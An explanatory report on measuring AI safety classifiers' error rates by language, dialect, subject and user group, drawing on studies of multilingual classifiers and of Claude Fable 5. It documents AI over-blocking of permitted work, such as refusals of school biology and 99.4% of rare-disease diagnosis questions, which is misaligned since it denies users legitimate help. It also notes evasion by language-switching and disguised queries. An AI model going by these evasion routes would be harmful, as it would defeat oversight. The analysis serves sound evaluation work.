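# Reporting the Error Rates of AI Safety Classifiers by Language, Dialect, Domain and User Group

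## Error rates, slices and what an average hides

A safety classifier is an automated system that judges whether a request to an AI model, or the model's answer, breaks a safety policy. Developers of large language models run these classifiers alongside the model to keep it from helping with, for example, bioweapons or cyberattacks. The classifiers sometimes block harmless requests (over-blocking) or let harmful ones through (missed harm). Developers often publish a single error rate averaged over all their users. That rate can be low even if the classifier fails almost everyone who writes in a particular language or works in a particular field, because those people account for little of the traffic. To find such failures, an evaluator has to compute error rates separately for subsets of requests or users, known as slices.

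### From request to answer

Claude Fable 5, which the US company Anthropic released in June 2026, runs classifiers on every request, starting when it arrives. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, stored memory, files or web search results can trigger a block, as can what the user typed.

The classifier converts this material into a score and compares the score with a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a version that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It is a probe, a small model that reads the main model's internal activations and therefore costs very little to run. With $s(x)$ for the score of request $x$ and $\tau$ for the threshold, the rule is:

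$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x) > \tau$$

A flag does not always lead to a refusal. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open classifier for incoming prompts, lists blocking, logging, rerouting and escalation as possible responses. On Fable 5, a flagged request usually falls back to a less capable Claude model, and the user sees a notice. That model has its own safety systems, which may block the request again. Programmers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get no fallback unless they set one up.

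If the request passes, a second check covers the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for Anthropic. It recomputes the score after every token (a word or piece of a word) and stops the answer as soon as the score crosses the threshold, so a user can lose an answer halfway through.

Running a large classifier on every request takes a lot of compute, so developers may first screen requests with one that needs less. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower one pass, those that score above the upper one trigger a flag, and a larger language model classifies the rest. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar two-stage system on a month of production traffic to a Claude model. The first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the final refusal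 rate was 0.05%. Only about one escalation in a hundred ended in a refusal, so the first stage's flag rate is a poor measure of over-blocking.

Developers also train the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Changing a trained refusal means changing the model, whereas a developer can recalibrate or replace a classifier and leave the model alone. Users can rarely tell a trained refusal from a classifier's block. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they experience the classifier's precautionary blocks "as a model refusing to respond".

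Sharma and colleagues measured model refusals and classifier blocks together on 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model refused 3.6% of the queries and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, so about 7% went unanswered. Users are affected by the error rate of the whole safeguard, which includes the classifiers, the trained refusals and whatever happens after a flag, while an engineer trying to fix the classifier needs the classifier's own rate.

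### Two error rates and one threshold

Take 10,000 requests, 200 of them harmful. (These are invented numbers, and the harmful share is probably much higher than in ordinary traffic.)

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Harmful requests | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| All requests | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful requests that it lets through:

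$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{harmless and blocked}}{\text{all harmless}} = \frac{98}{9{,}800} = 1\%$$

$$\text{FNR} = \frac{\text{harmful and let through}}{\text{all harmful}} = \frac{20}{200} = 10\%$$

Each rate uses only one row of the table. An FPR of 1% therefore gives no information about missed harm, and a classifier that blocked nothing would have an FPR of 0%.

Both formulas also depend on someone first sorting the requests into harmless and harmful, and a developer may draw that line differently from its users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a false positive as the classifier firing on content outside its intended scope. That scope includes "dual-use" research such as virology, which can serve medicine or weapons. By this definition, blocking a vaccine researcher's question can count as correct even if the researcher's purpose is honest.

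Once the labels are in place, the threshold trades one error for the other. Here is the same imaginary classifier at three settings:

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | FPR | Harmful requests let through | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 490 | 5% | 6 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 98 | 1% | 20 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 49 | 0.5% | 50 | 25% |

A developer can improve either the false positive rate (FPR) or the false negative rate (FNR) by letting the other get worse, which is the main reason to publish both at the same threshold. For example, the smaller of the two *HaloGuard 1.0* models averages an FPR of 4.3% and an FNR of 9.5% across seven public benchmarks.

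Developers choose the setting in different ways. Sharma and colleagues set caps on the FPR, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those caps. One cap let the classifiers add at most half a percentage point to the FPR on multi-turn WildChat queries. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of errors, with a weight of 50 for a false alarm on ordinary prompts, 5 for a missed attack and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question. They reason that blocking ordinary users is almost never acceptable, but that occasionally blocking a security question is acceptable. This choice is defensible for a mass product, but it puts most of the over-blocking on people who work in security.

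Anthropic also blocks some requests it believes are probably harmless, as a precaution. It calls these the safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In cybersecurity, the margin includes low-risk activities such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many such requests but still blocks a large fraction of them. These intentional blocks are still false positives under the definition above.

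Improving a classifier can lower both error rates at once, which changing its threshold cannot do. In practice, developers tend to make both kinds of change together. An early prototype by Sharma and colleagues refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, while a later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Between the two versions, they recalibrated the thresholds, rewrote the rules for the training data and enlarged the data set, so the drop does not show how much the threshold change contributed.

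### The pooled rate as a weighted sum

A pooled rate is one error rate over all slices together. Suppose slice $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $n$ harmless requests. The classifier blocks $n_k \cdot \text{FPR}_k$ of them, and adding up the slices and dividing by $n$ gives:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_k w_k \, \text{FPR}_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{n_k}{n}$$

The overall false positive rate is the average of the slices' rates, weighted by each slice's share of harmless requests. The overall false negative rate is weighted by each slice's share of harmful requests, which can be very different. A subject that makes up 3% of harmless requests might account for a third of the harmful ones.

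Consider an invented service where 97% of harmless sessions concern general topics and 3% concern biology. The classifier blocks 1% of the general sessions and every biology session:

$$0.97 \times 1\% + 0.03 \times 100\% = 0.97\% + 3\% = 3.97\%$$

Here the biology sessions are 3% of the total but produce about three quarters of the mistaken blocks, and a biologist cannot use the service for biology at all. The pooled rate of 3.97% hides this, because a classifier that blocked 3.97% of sessions in both slices would have the same pooled rate. Someone who reads only that figure will probably assume that about one harmless session in 25 is blocked for every user.

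The pooled rate can also change while the classifier stays the same. If biology users, who have the worst experience, give up on the product and two thirds of their sessions disappear, biology falls to about 1% of harmless sessions and the pooled FPR drops to about 2%.

The shares in this example are made up, but Anthropic did deliberately block almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. Ordinary test results show less extreme gaps. When Kramár and colleagues used the Gemini 2.5 Flash model as a classifier, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts and 14.09% of harmless security questions, yet its overall error was 2.04%. That average isn't a pooled FPR, because it includes missed attacks and uses weights the researchers chose. But the small weight on security questions keeps their high error rate from raising the average much, just as a small share of traffic would. Sharma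 and colleagues found a comparable spread within a single subject. Their classifiers had an FPR of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of much harder science questions.

### Blocked out of what?

Even a correct count of blocks gives different percentages depending on what the developer divides it by. For example, 100 users might each hold 10 sessions of 10 harmless requests, and the classifier might block 100 of those 10,000 requests.

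| | Requests blocked | Sessions with a block | Users with a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block for each user | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| All blocks fall on one user | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Both rows have the same rate per request. In the first row, every user has been blocked once. In the second, 99 users have noticed no blocks and the product is useless to the remaining one. Reporting all three rates would distinguish the two cases but would not identify that user.

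The other choice is whether to count all traffic or only harmless traffic. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that the safeguards trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions". This is a trigger rate, so its numerator includes sessions that the classifiers were right to stop, and its denominator includes harmful sessions. In the table of 10,000 requests above, 278 trigger the classifier, so the trigger rate is 2.78%, while the FPR is 1%. If nearly all sessions are harmless, the pooled FPR per session cannot be much higher than the trigger rate. The FPR for a single slice still can be, and the trigger rate does not limit how much harm the classifiers miss.

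The two denominators are easy to confuse, as Anthropic's own publications show. Cunningham and colleagues report that 0.05% of all production queries were refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same work, calls this the refusal rate "on harmless queries". The numerical difference is probably tiny, since most queries are harmless, but the second wording describes an FPR, and nobody had sorted the queries to compute one. The summary also reports an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but that older figure was the increase in refusal rate over an unguarded model, on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison of systems on production traffic lists 0.073% for the previous generation, at a newly calibrated threshold, which makes the drop about a third.

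Relative improvements also don't show how often a classifier still intervenes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. An 85% fall could mean that the block rate dropped from 100% to 15%, which a biologist would still find hard to work with, or from 1% to 0.15%.

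How an evaluator counts refusals can matter even more for missed harm. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening genetic designs made with AI, includes a test of whether language models can tell toxin sequences from benign ones. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the benign ones. Across the test, the share of toxins detected differs by an order of magnitude depending on whether the evaluator drops those refusals or counts them as detections. Dropping them changes the mix under test, because it removes far more toxins than benign sequences.

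### Disaggregated evaluation

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring and reporting performance separately for each slice. The practice comes from research on fairness in machine learning. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out that it parallels the US rule that drug trials report results by race, gender and age. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a short document giving its error rates and decision thresholds, broken down by single attributes and by combinations such as age and gender (intersectional slices). One of their two sample cards covered a classifier for toxic comments, whose first version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

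## Error rates by language and dialect

Error rates are easier to compare by language than by most other attributes, because an evaluator can translate a set of test prompts and run the same test in each language. Studies from 2025 and 2026 consistently show that safety classifiers do worse in some languages than in others, but the type of error that increases differs between studies. Some classifiers block most harmless requests in a language, while others let most harmful ones through.

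### Over-blocking in Hindi and Thai

The smaller of the two *HaloGuard 1.0* models has 0.8 billion parameters (0.8B) and an FPR of 4.3% on English benchmarks. In Indic languages its FPR is 68.5%, and in Southeast Asian languages it is 62.7%. These are the rates for both models on a multilingual test:

| Language group | FPR, 0.8B | FNR, 0.8B | FPR, 4B | FNR, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
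| European / Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

Astroware AI developed the classifier and ran these tests itself. A developer has little reason to exaggerate its own failures, so the high error rates are probably real, but Astroware also chose the test and the threshold.

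The English FPR in this table is 22.1%. The 4.3% figure comes from separate benchmarks, and the harmless prompts in the multilingual test seem to be harder, so comparing 4.3% with 68.5% mixes the effect of the language with the effect of the test. Within the multilingual test, over-blocking still roughly triples between English and the Indic group. Astroware describes over-blocking in the other groups as four to five times the English level, but it uses 4.3% as the English figure. In the table, the 0.8B model's FPR for each of these groups is within a percentage point of English or below it.

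"Indic" and "Southeast Asian" probably mean one language each. Astroware trained the classifier on eight Indic and six Southeast Asian languages, but PolyGuardPrompts, the public benchmark it used for multilingual testing, covers 17 languages, of which only Hindi is Indic and only Thai is Southeast Asian. Weighting each group by its number of languages in that benchmark gives:

$$\frac{22.1 + 10 \times 16.2 + 3 \times 22.5 + 22.9 + 68.5 + 62.7}{17} = 23.9\%$$

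This matches the multilingual average that Astroware reports. So the table probably has no results for Bengali, Tamil, Vietnamese or Indonesian, and it certainly has none for the seven African languages in the training data. The average also hides the problem, because the 15 languages other than Hindi and Thai average 18.3%.

Since the FNR stays fairly low in Hindi and Thai, the classifier might seem merely too cautious there, which Astroware could fix by raising the threshold. The sum of the two error rates suggests otherwise. Suppose a classifier ignores the content of prompts and flags a share $q$ of them at random. Its FPR is then $q$ and its FNR is $1-q$, so

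$$\text{FPR} + \text{FNR} = 100\%$$

whatever the threshold. For the 0.8B model, the sum is 22.4% in English, 74.3% in Hindi and 71.4% in Thai. In the last two languages the model has a lot of trouble telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, and raising the threshold would mostly replace over-blocking with missed harm.

The 4B model is five times larger but only somewhat better, with sums of 70.0% in Hindi and 64.6% in Thai. It over-blocks less in both languages but misses more harm. Astroware takes this as evidence that the cause is thin coverage of the boundary between harmful and harmless requests in these languages rather than model size.

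IBM's Granite Guardian classifiers also have trouble with Hindi and Thai. *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025) tested five classifiers on four public data sets covering 18 languages. Only one data set included harmless prompts, and Vajjala used it to test only two of the classifiers, both versions of Granite Guardian. Both flagged too many harmless prompts, and the gap between their accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts was much wider in Swahili, Thai and Hindi. Vajjala concludes that all the models over-identify harm, but a test of two models can't support that. IBM appears to have trained Granite Guardian only on English examples, while Astroware used dozens of languages. If both struggle with harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai, adding translated training data is probably not a complete fix.

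### Missed harm in other tests

Vajjala's other three data sets contain only prompts that their makers labelled harmful. All five classifiers caught more of these prompts in some languages than in others. For example, the smaller Granite Guardian flagged a question about how to make a train crash in English, but not in Bengali, Swahili, Thai or Vietnamese. So Thai speakers can run into both false positives and false negatives with the same classifier.

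Missed harm is much the larger problem in the results of Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*. They extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 language settings, then had language models write queries that break or respect each rule, directly in the target language. The plain queries state the request openly. In the disguised ones, the same violation appears as a professional or bureaucratic inquiry. These are the results for some existing classifiers, pooled over all the languages:

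| Classifier | FNR, plain | FPR, plain | FNR, disguised | FPR, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 54% | 46% | 53% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 3% | 97% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 56% | 6% | 96% | 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 33% | 22% | 79% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 6% | 27% | 28% | 0% |

The gpt-oss-safeguard model did best, but Zhao and colleagues gave it the relevant rule for each query, while the other models relied on the idea of harm they had learned in training. Many of the rules concern obligations on AI developers and deployers, which ordinary safety classifiers don't cover. One of the 13 settings is English, and none is Indic or Southeast Asian. The study is therefore better evidence about unfamiliar rules than about unfamiliar languages. Zhao and colleagues report per-language scores only for their own classifier, which they trained on the benchmark's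 rules. On plain queries, its F1 score (a combined measure of how many harmful queries it catches and how many of its flags are right) ranges only from 0.95 to 0.99 across the 13 settings.

### The same language in different letters

A single error rate for each language may be too coarse. Bangla, or Bengali, has roughly 250 million speakers, who write it online in Bangla script, in Latin letters (romanized Bangla), or mixed with words from English, Hindi or Urdu (code-mixed Bangla). *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,049 test prompts in all three forms, with the same labels. Because the prompts are the same, a difference in results between the forms can't come from one form having harder questions.

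They ran three existing classifiers on the harmful prompts, along with one of their own. One of the three came from *IndicGuard* (2026), which describes classifiers trained on 11 languages. In its own tests, one version had an accuracy on user prompts of 87.3% in English, 84.4% in Hindi and 84.1% in Kannada, so its gaps between languages looked modest. Kabir and colleagues' results for missed harm are less reassuring:

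| Classifier | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

PolyGuard-Qwen and IndicGuard miss roughly twice the share of harmful prompts when the text is romanized, so a figure for "Bangla" is more informative if it specifies the script. Llama Guard 3 misses a slightly smaller share in romanized text, possibly because it processes Latin script better, or because it flags unfamiliar Latin text more readily, including harmless text.

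Kabir and colleagues also used six general-purpose language models as classifiers. On average, these missed 47.0% of the harmful prompts in Bangla script and 63.4% in romanized form. The size of the increase varied widely by model. Command A+'s miss rate rose from 49.2% to 87.8%, but Gemma 4's rose only from 47.4% to 49.1%, so at least some language models can read romanized Bangla.

Code-mixing had a small effect on average. The paper's opening example, a request for help disposing of a corpse, is far from typical. All six models flagged it in Bangla script, and five of them passed it in code-mixed form. The real effect of code-mixing could be larger than the average suggests, because the mixed prompts were made by swapping about 40% of the words for translations, which the paper acknowledges doesn't follow the grammar of natural code-switching.

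The six language models in this study had a low over-blocking rate, wrongly flagging only 0.8% of the safe prompts in Bangla script, but most of those prompts were easy to pass. Of the 698 safe prompts, 576 are product reviews turned into customer-support requests with fixed templates, and a complaint about a late delivery is much easier to pass than a question about medication doses. The same templates make the BanglaShield classifier's very low miss rates hard to interpret. BanglaShield was trained on prompts from the same six sources, so it may partly have learned to recognise the sources.

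### Chat models

The studies above tested separate classifiers. Two others tested how chat models respond, which mostly reflects the refusals that developers train into them.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten chat models on the same 500 prompts in each of 12 Indic languages. Native speakers translated the prompts, 125 of which were harmless, such as a question about the capital of Kerala. The paper reports that most refusal rates on the harmless prompts were 4–9%, but Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi and 30.4% in Bengali, and Qwen 1.5 7B refused 33.6% in Hindi.

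These two models also gave the most unsafe answers, at 45.5% and 49.5% of their responses, so frequent refusals did not indicate good protection against harm, as with HaloGuard in Hindi. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, but Llama 4 still refused 23.2% of the harmless prompts in Telugu.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri emphasise that the 12 versions of a prompt all received the same safety label only 12.8% of the time. This is a demanding standard, because one deviation out of 12 is enough to fail it. If each version independently received the prompt's usual label with probability $p$, then

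$$p^{12} = 0.128 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.84$$

So the figure would be compatible with each version getting the usual label about 84% of the time. Some of the remaining variation is probably unrelated to language, because the models ran at a setting that makes their answers partly random. The labels are inconsistent, but the refusal rates for each language are more useful for deciding whether Punjabi speakers can use a product.

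In the other test, a government exercise, AI safety institutes and similar bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). Human annotators judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. The report gives a mean acceptability of 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, without identifying which is which. Results in all the languages were within about 10–15% of the English results.

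The kind of harm mattered at least as much as the language. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of them. Responses about intellectual property were the safest in most languages. English was usually the best-protected language, but on privacy its acceptability was about 8% below the best non-English language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

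These rates come from one run per language with few annotators, and some languages had only part of the test. Cantonese, for example, did not differ significantly from English in how often responses were unacceptable, but its test covered only privacy, sensitive information and intellectual property, which left out the harm type with the largest language gaps.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it tested | Harmless prompts | Larger problem |
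|---|---|---|---|
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | Two classifiers, probably 17 languages | Yes, apparently hard ones | Over-blocking, in two language groups |
| Vajjala | Five classifiers, 18 languages | For two classifiers only | Both |
| Zhao and colleagues | Classifiers, 13 language settings | Yes, close to the harmful ones | Missed harm |
| Kabir and colleagues | Classifiers and chat models, Bangla | Yes, mostly customer-support requests | Missed harm |
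| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Ten chat models, 12 Indic languages | 125 per language | Depends on the model |
| Vij and colleagues | Two chat models, ten languages | Some, counted together with the harmful ones | Missed harm |

Part of the disagreement comes from the prompts. A test with only harmful prompts cannot detect over-blocking, and a test with very easy harmless prompts will make over-blocking look rare. Definitions of harm also differ. About a quarter of the unsafe prompts in the Bangla test are insults or discriminatory remarks that don't ask for dangerous help, and a classifier built to catch dangerous requests might let them through by design.

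The classifiers also differ widely in how they trade off the two errors. When a classifier can't interpret a language, it gives harmful and harmless prompts similar scores. It then over-blocks if most of those scores are above the threshold and misses harm if most are below it.

On BabelSafe's disguised queries, the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 misses 97% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless queries. The 1B version misses 53% and wrongly flags 45%. The two rates add up to 98% for each version. Random guessing would give a total of 100%, so both versions are close to random guessing.

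Whether a classifier mostly over-blocks or mostly misses harm in a language depends partly on where the developer sets the threshold. Adding the two error rates together gives a quick check on whether the classifier works in that language at all.

A chat model can look safe when it has failed to understand the request. In the Bangla study, Command A+ rarely complied with harmful requests in romanized Bangla. But for prompts that were merely offensive and deserved a useful reply, its share of appropriate responses fell from 71.0% in Bangla script to 25.2% in romanized form. Vij and colleagues also found more gibberish and invented content in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. A nonsensical answer to a bomb-making question does no harm, but the safeguard shouldn't get credit for it, because a better model that understands the question may well give a harmful answer.

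### Causes of the language gaps

The best-documented cause of differences in error rates between languages is training data that contains only harmful or only harmless examples in some languages. For an early version of its classifier, Astroware translated only the harmful examples into other languages. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

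A standard formula shows why. Let $x$ be the content of a prompt and $L$ its language. The odds that the prompt is harmful, in logarithms, are:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x, L)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x, L)} = \log\frac{P(x\mid \text{harmful}, L)}{P(x\mid \text{harmless}, L)} + \log\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid L)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid L)}$$

The first term on the right-hand side is the evidence from the content. The second depends only on the proportion of training examples in that language that are harmful. If nearly all of them are, the second term becomes so large that no content, however harmless, can outweigh it. Attackers switch languages to get past safeguards, so a developer who collects real attacks without also collecting ordinary conversations in the same languages could easily create this problem by accident.

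Too many harmless examples in the data cause a classifier to miss harmful prompts. When Astroware first merged its translations without controls, harmless translated prompts dominated the data, and the classifier caught fewer harmful prompts even in English. Astroware then balanced harmful and harmless examples within each language.

This seems to have worked for several scripts. On the multilingual test, the 0.8B model's FPRs for Arabic and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean are almost the same as its FPR for English. A general tendency to flag non-Latin script therefore can't explain the results for Hindi and Thai.

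Astroware's published figures don't support its explanation for the high over-blocking in Indic and Southeast Asian languages, which is that they have the smallest share of harmful examples in the training data. Their shares are 28.7% and 30.1%, against 45.4% for English. But the share is even smaller for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), European languages (26.7%) and Arabic-script languages (27.7%), and over-blocking is far lower in all of them. The formula also predicts that a small share of harmful examples makes a classifier more permissive.

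The total amount of data doesn't explain the gap either. The eight Indic languages make up 10.5% of the training data, an average of about 1.3% each, which is the same as the average for the 19 European and Semitic languages.

Other explanations fit better. Astroware says it held back more material from training in these languages, which could leave whole topics out of the training data even where its volume looks normal. The translations may also be worse, or the underlying language model, Qwen3.5, may be weaker in Hindi and Thai. Comparing the 0.8B and 4B models can't separate these possibilities, because both build on the same model family and data. Astroware is probably right that a larger model alone won't solve the problem, but it has not established which data are missing.

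Good training data is hard to produce in less-resourced languages. The language models that Astroware used as translators often refused to translate harmful prompts. This typically removed 5–20% of the prompts in each language, and more in the less-resourced ones. In one case, a refusal written in Swahili ended up in the training data as an example of a harmless prompt. Automatic quality checks can also fail. In a pilot for Amharic, a model that checked whether translations kept their harmful intent rejected 29 out of 30, although manual review found them accurate. Astroware turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, the languages with the least data, so their translations get less quality control than the others.

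Word splitting is another possible cause. A word that was rare in a model's training text may break into many small tokens that carry little meaning. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked 5,000 of their prompts with two multilingual tokenizers, the programs that split the words. Both could represent all the text, so missing characters are an unlikely cause. They also produced only 1.3 and 1.5 tokens per word, but the chat models in the study use different tokenizers, which may split the same words much more finely.

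The simplest explanation for errors on romanized and code-switched text is that developers leave such text out of their data. Astroware told its translators to write Hindi in Devanagari script, not Latin letters, and each of its translated prompts is in a single language. It lists mixtures such as Hinglish (Hindi and English) and Taglish (Tagalog and English) as only partly covered. Romanized spelling also varies from writer to writer, so the same word may reach the classifier in several forms, most of them rare. The Bangla study probably understates this difficulty, because a single translation model romanized all its prompts.

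### Dialects of one language

Evidence on dialect is older and less direct than evidence on language. The best-known study, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used collections of tweets. Classifiers trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English.

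The error began with the human annotators. Some words are insults in one variety of English but ordinary or friendly in another, and an annotator who doesn't know the variety may mark them as offensive. Annotators labelled fewer tweets as offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect each tweet was likely to be in. The training data were plentiful but mislabelled, so collecting more data labelled the same way would not have helped.

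It is unclear how far this carries over to current safeguards. Hate speech detectors judge whether a text is offensive, whereas classifiers for chatbot requests often judge whether the user wants dangerous help. Astroware treats these as separate tasks. Its classifier is supposed to ignore an insult that contains no request, and its training data pair harmful and harmless prompts that use the same alarming words. A classifier that actually judges intent should be less sensitive to slang. But the original problem applies directly to safety classifiers that also cover hate speech or harassment, as some do.

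*DIA-HARM* (2026) covers many more varieties (50 dialects of English), but it tests disinformation detectors. Its results can show whether dialect affects a text classifier's performance, but they don't give an FPR or FNR for a chatbot's safeguard.

A few of the multilingual studies briefly cover regional varieties. Zhao and colleagues list French and Canadian French separately, and their classifier does about equally well on both, with F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.97 on plain queries and 0.88 and 0.90 on disguised ones. This is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle Québec slang, because both varieties are well-resourced written standards and the queries were generated by language models.

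Translated training data probably make the problem worse. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, language models tend to translate everything into clean, formal, standard prose, so a terse or slangy request becomes a polished sentence. Even a large set of such translations gives a classifier few examples of the informal or nonstandard language many people use. Astroware instructs its translators to keep the original tone and register, but it publishes error rates by language group, which don't show whether this works.

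The effect is harder to measure for dialect than for language. Software can usually identify a language from its script and most common words, so a developer can automatically sort real traffic by language and compute a block rate for each.

Two dialects of one language share a script and most of their vocabulary, so a short prompt may contain none of the features that distinguish them, such as the African American English "she be working" for "she usually works". Many speakers also switch to the standard variety when they write to a machine. Sap and colleagues estimated dialect from the words in each tweet, which can reveal an average difference over thousands of tweets but is unreliable for a single message. Guessing a user's dialect can also amount to guessing their ethnicity or class, which a developer may have good reasons to avoid.

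Software can confuse even recognised languages. Vij and colleagues report that machine translation into Cantonese frequently confused it with Mandarin, though a Cantonese speaker can easily tell the two apart in writing. Astroware tags its training and evaluation data with two-letter language codes, a common system that has one code for Chinese, none for Cantonese, and no way to distinguish Hindi in Devanagari from Hindi in Latin letters. To report error rates for such varieties, a developer would need prompts that speakers deliberately wrote in them, or users willing to say how they speak.

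## Error rates by subject, profession and user identity

A request's subject can change a classifier's error rates even more than the request's language does. In the best-documented case, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published an average rate for the safeguard at launch, and outside testers soon found subjects where it blocked almost everything.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). In the announcement, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 would, for the time being, fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8 on most requests related to biology and chemistry. Both statements can be true because few sessions concern those subjects. Anthropic gave no separate trigger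 rate for biology and chemistry.

Outside testers got higher figures, mainly because their tests contain more science than ordinary traffic. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments for AI agents. It also cites Vals AI, another testing company, which reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

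Vals AI also scored Fable 5 twice on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The two scores differ only on questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the set.

The most detailed early breakdown by subject comes from *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated and pseudonymous study. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 15 for each of eight subjects, and sent each one to Fable 5 in a separate session:

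| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the same conditions, so Fable 5's safeguards caused the blocks, not the test set-up. The study used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample, and 15 is too few to show that the classifier really blocks school biology more often than virology. The overall rate of 36% is not very informative because it depends on which eight subjects the tester picked.

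The computer security result seems to conflict with the near-total refusals that Vals AI reported. The results probably differ because MMLU tests textbook knowledge, which Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to allow, while other tests require the model to carry out security tasks.

### A larger test on medical questions

A stronger test came in July. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, put 6,845 questions from eight medical benchmarks to the model and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers:

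| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosing rare diseases from symptoms | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Images of tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Findings of medical studies | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exams | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exams with clinical images | 400 | 8.0% |
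| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Radiology images | 429 | 0% |

Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any text benchmark. The benchmarks contain ordinary exam and diagnosis questions, so nearly all of Fable 5's refusals are over-blocking in the everyday sense.

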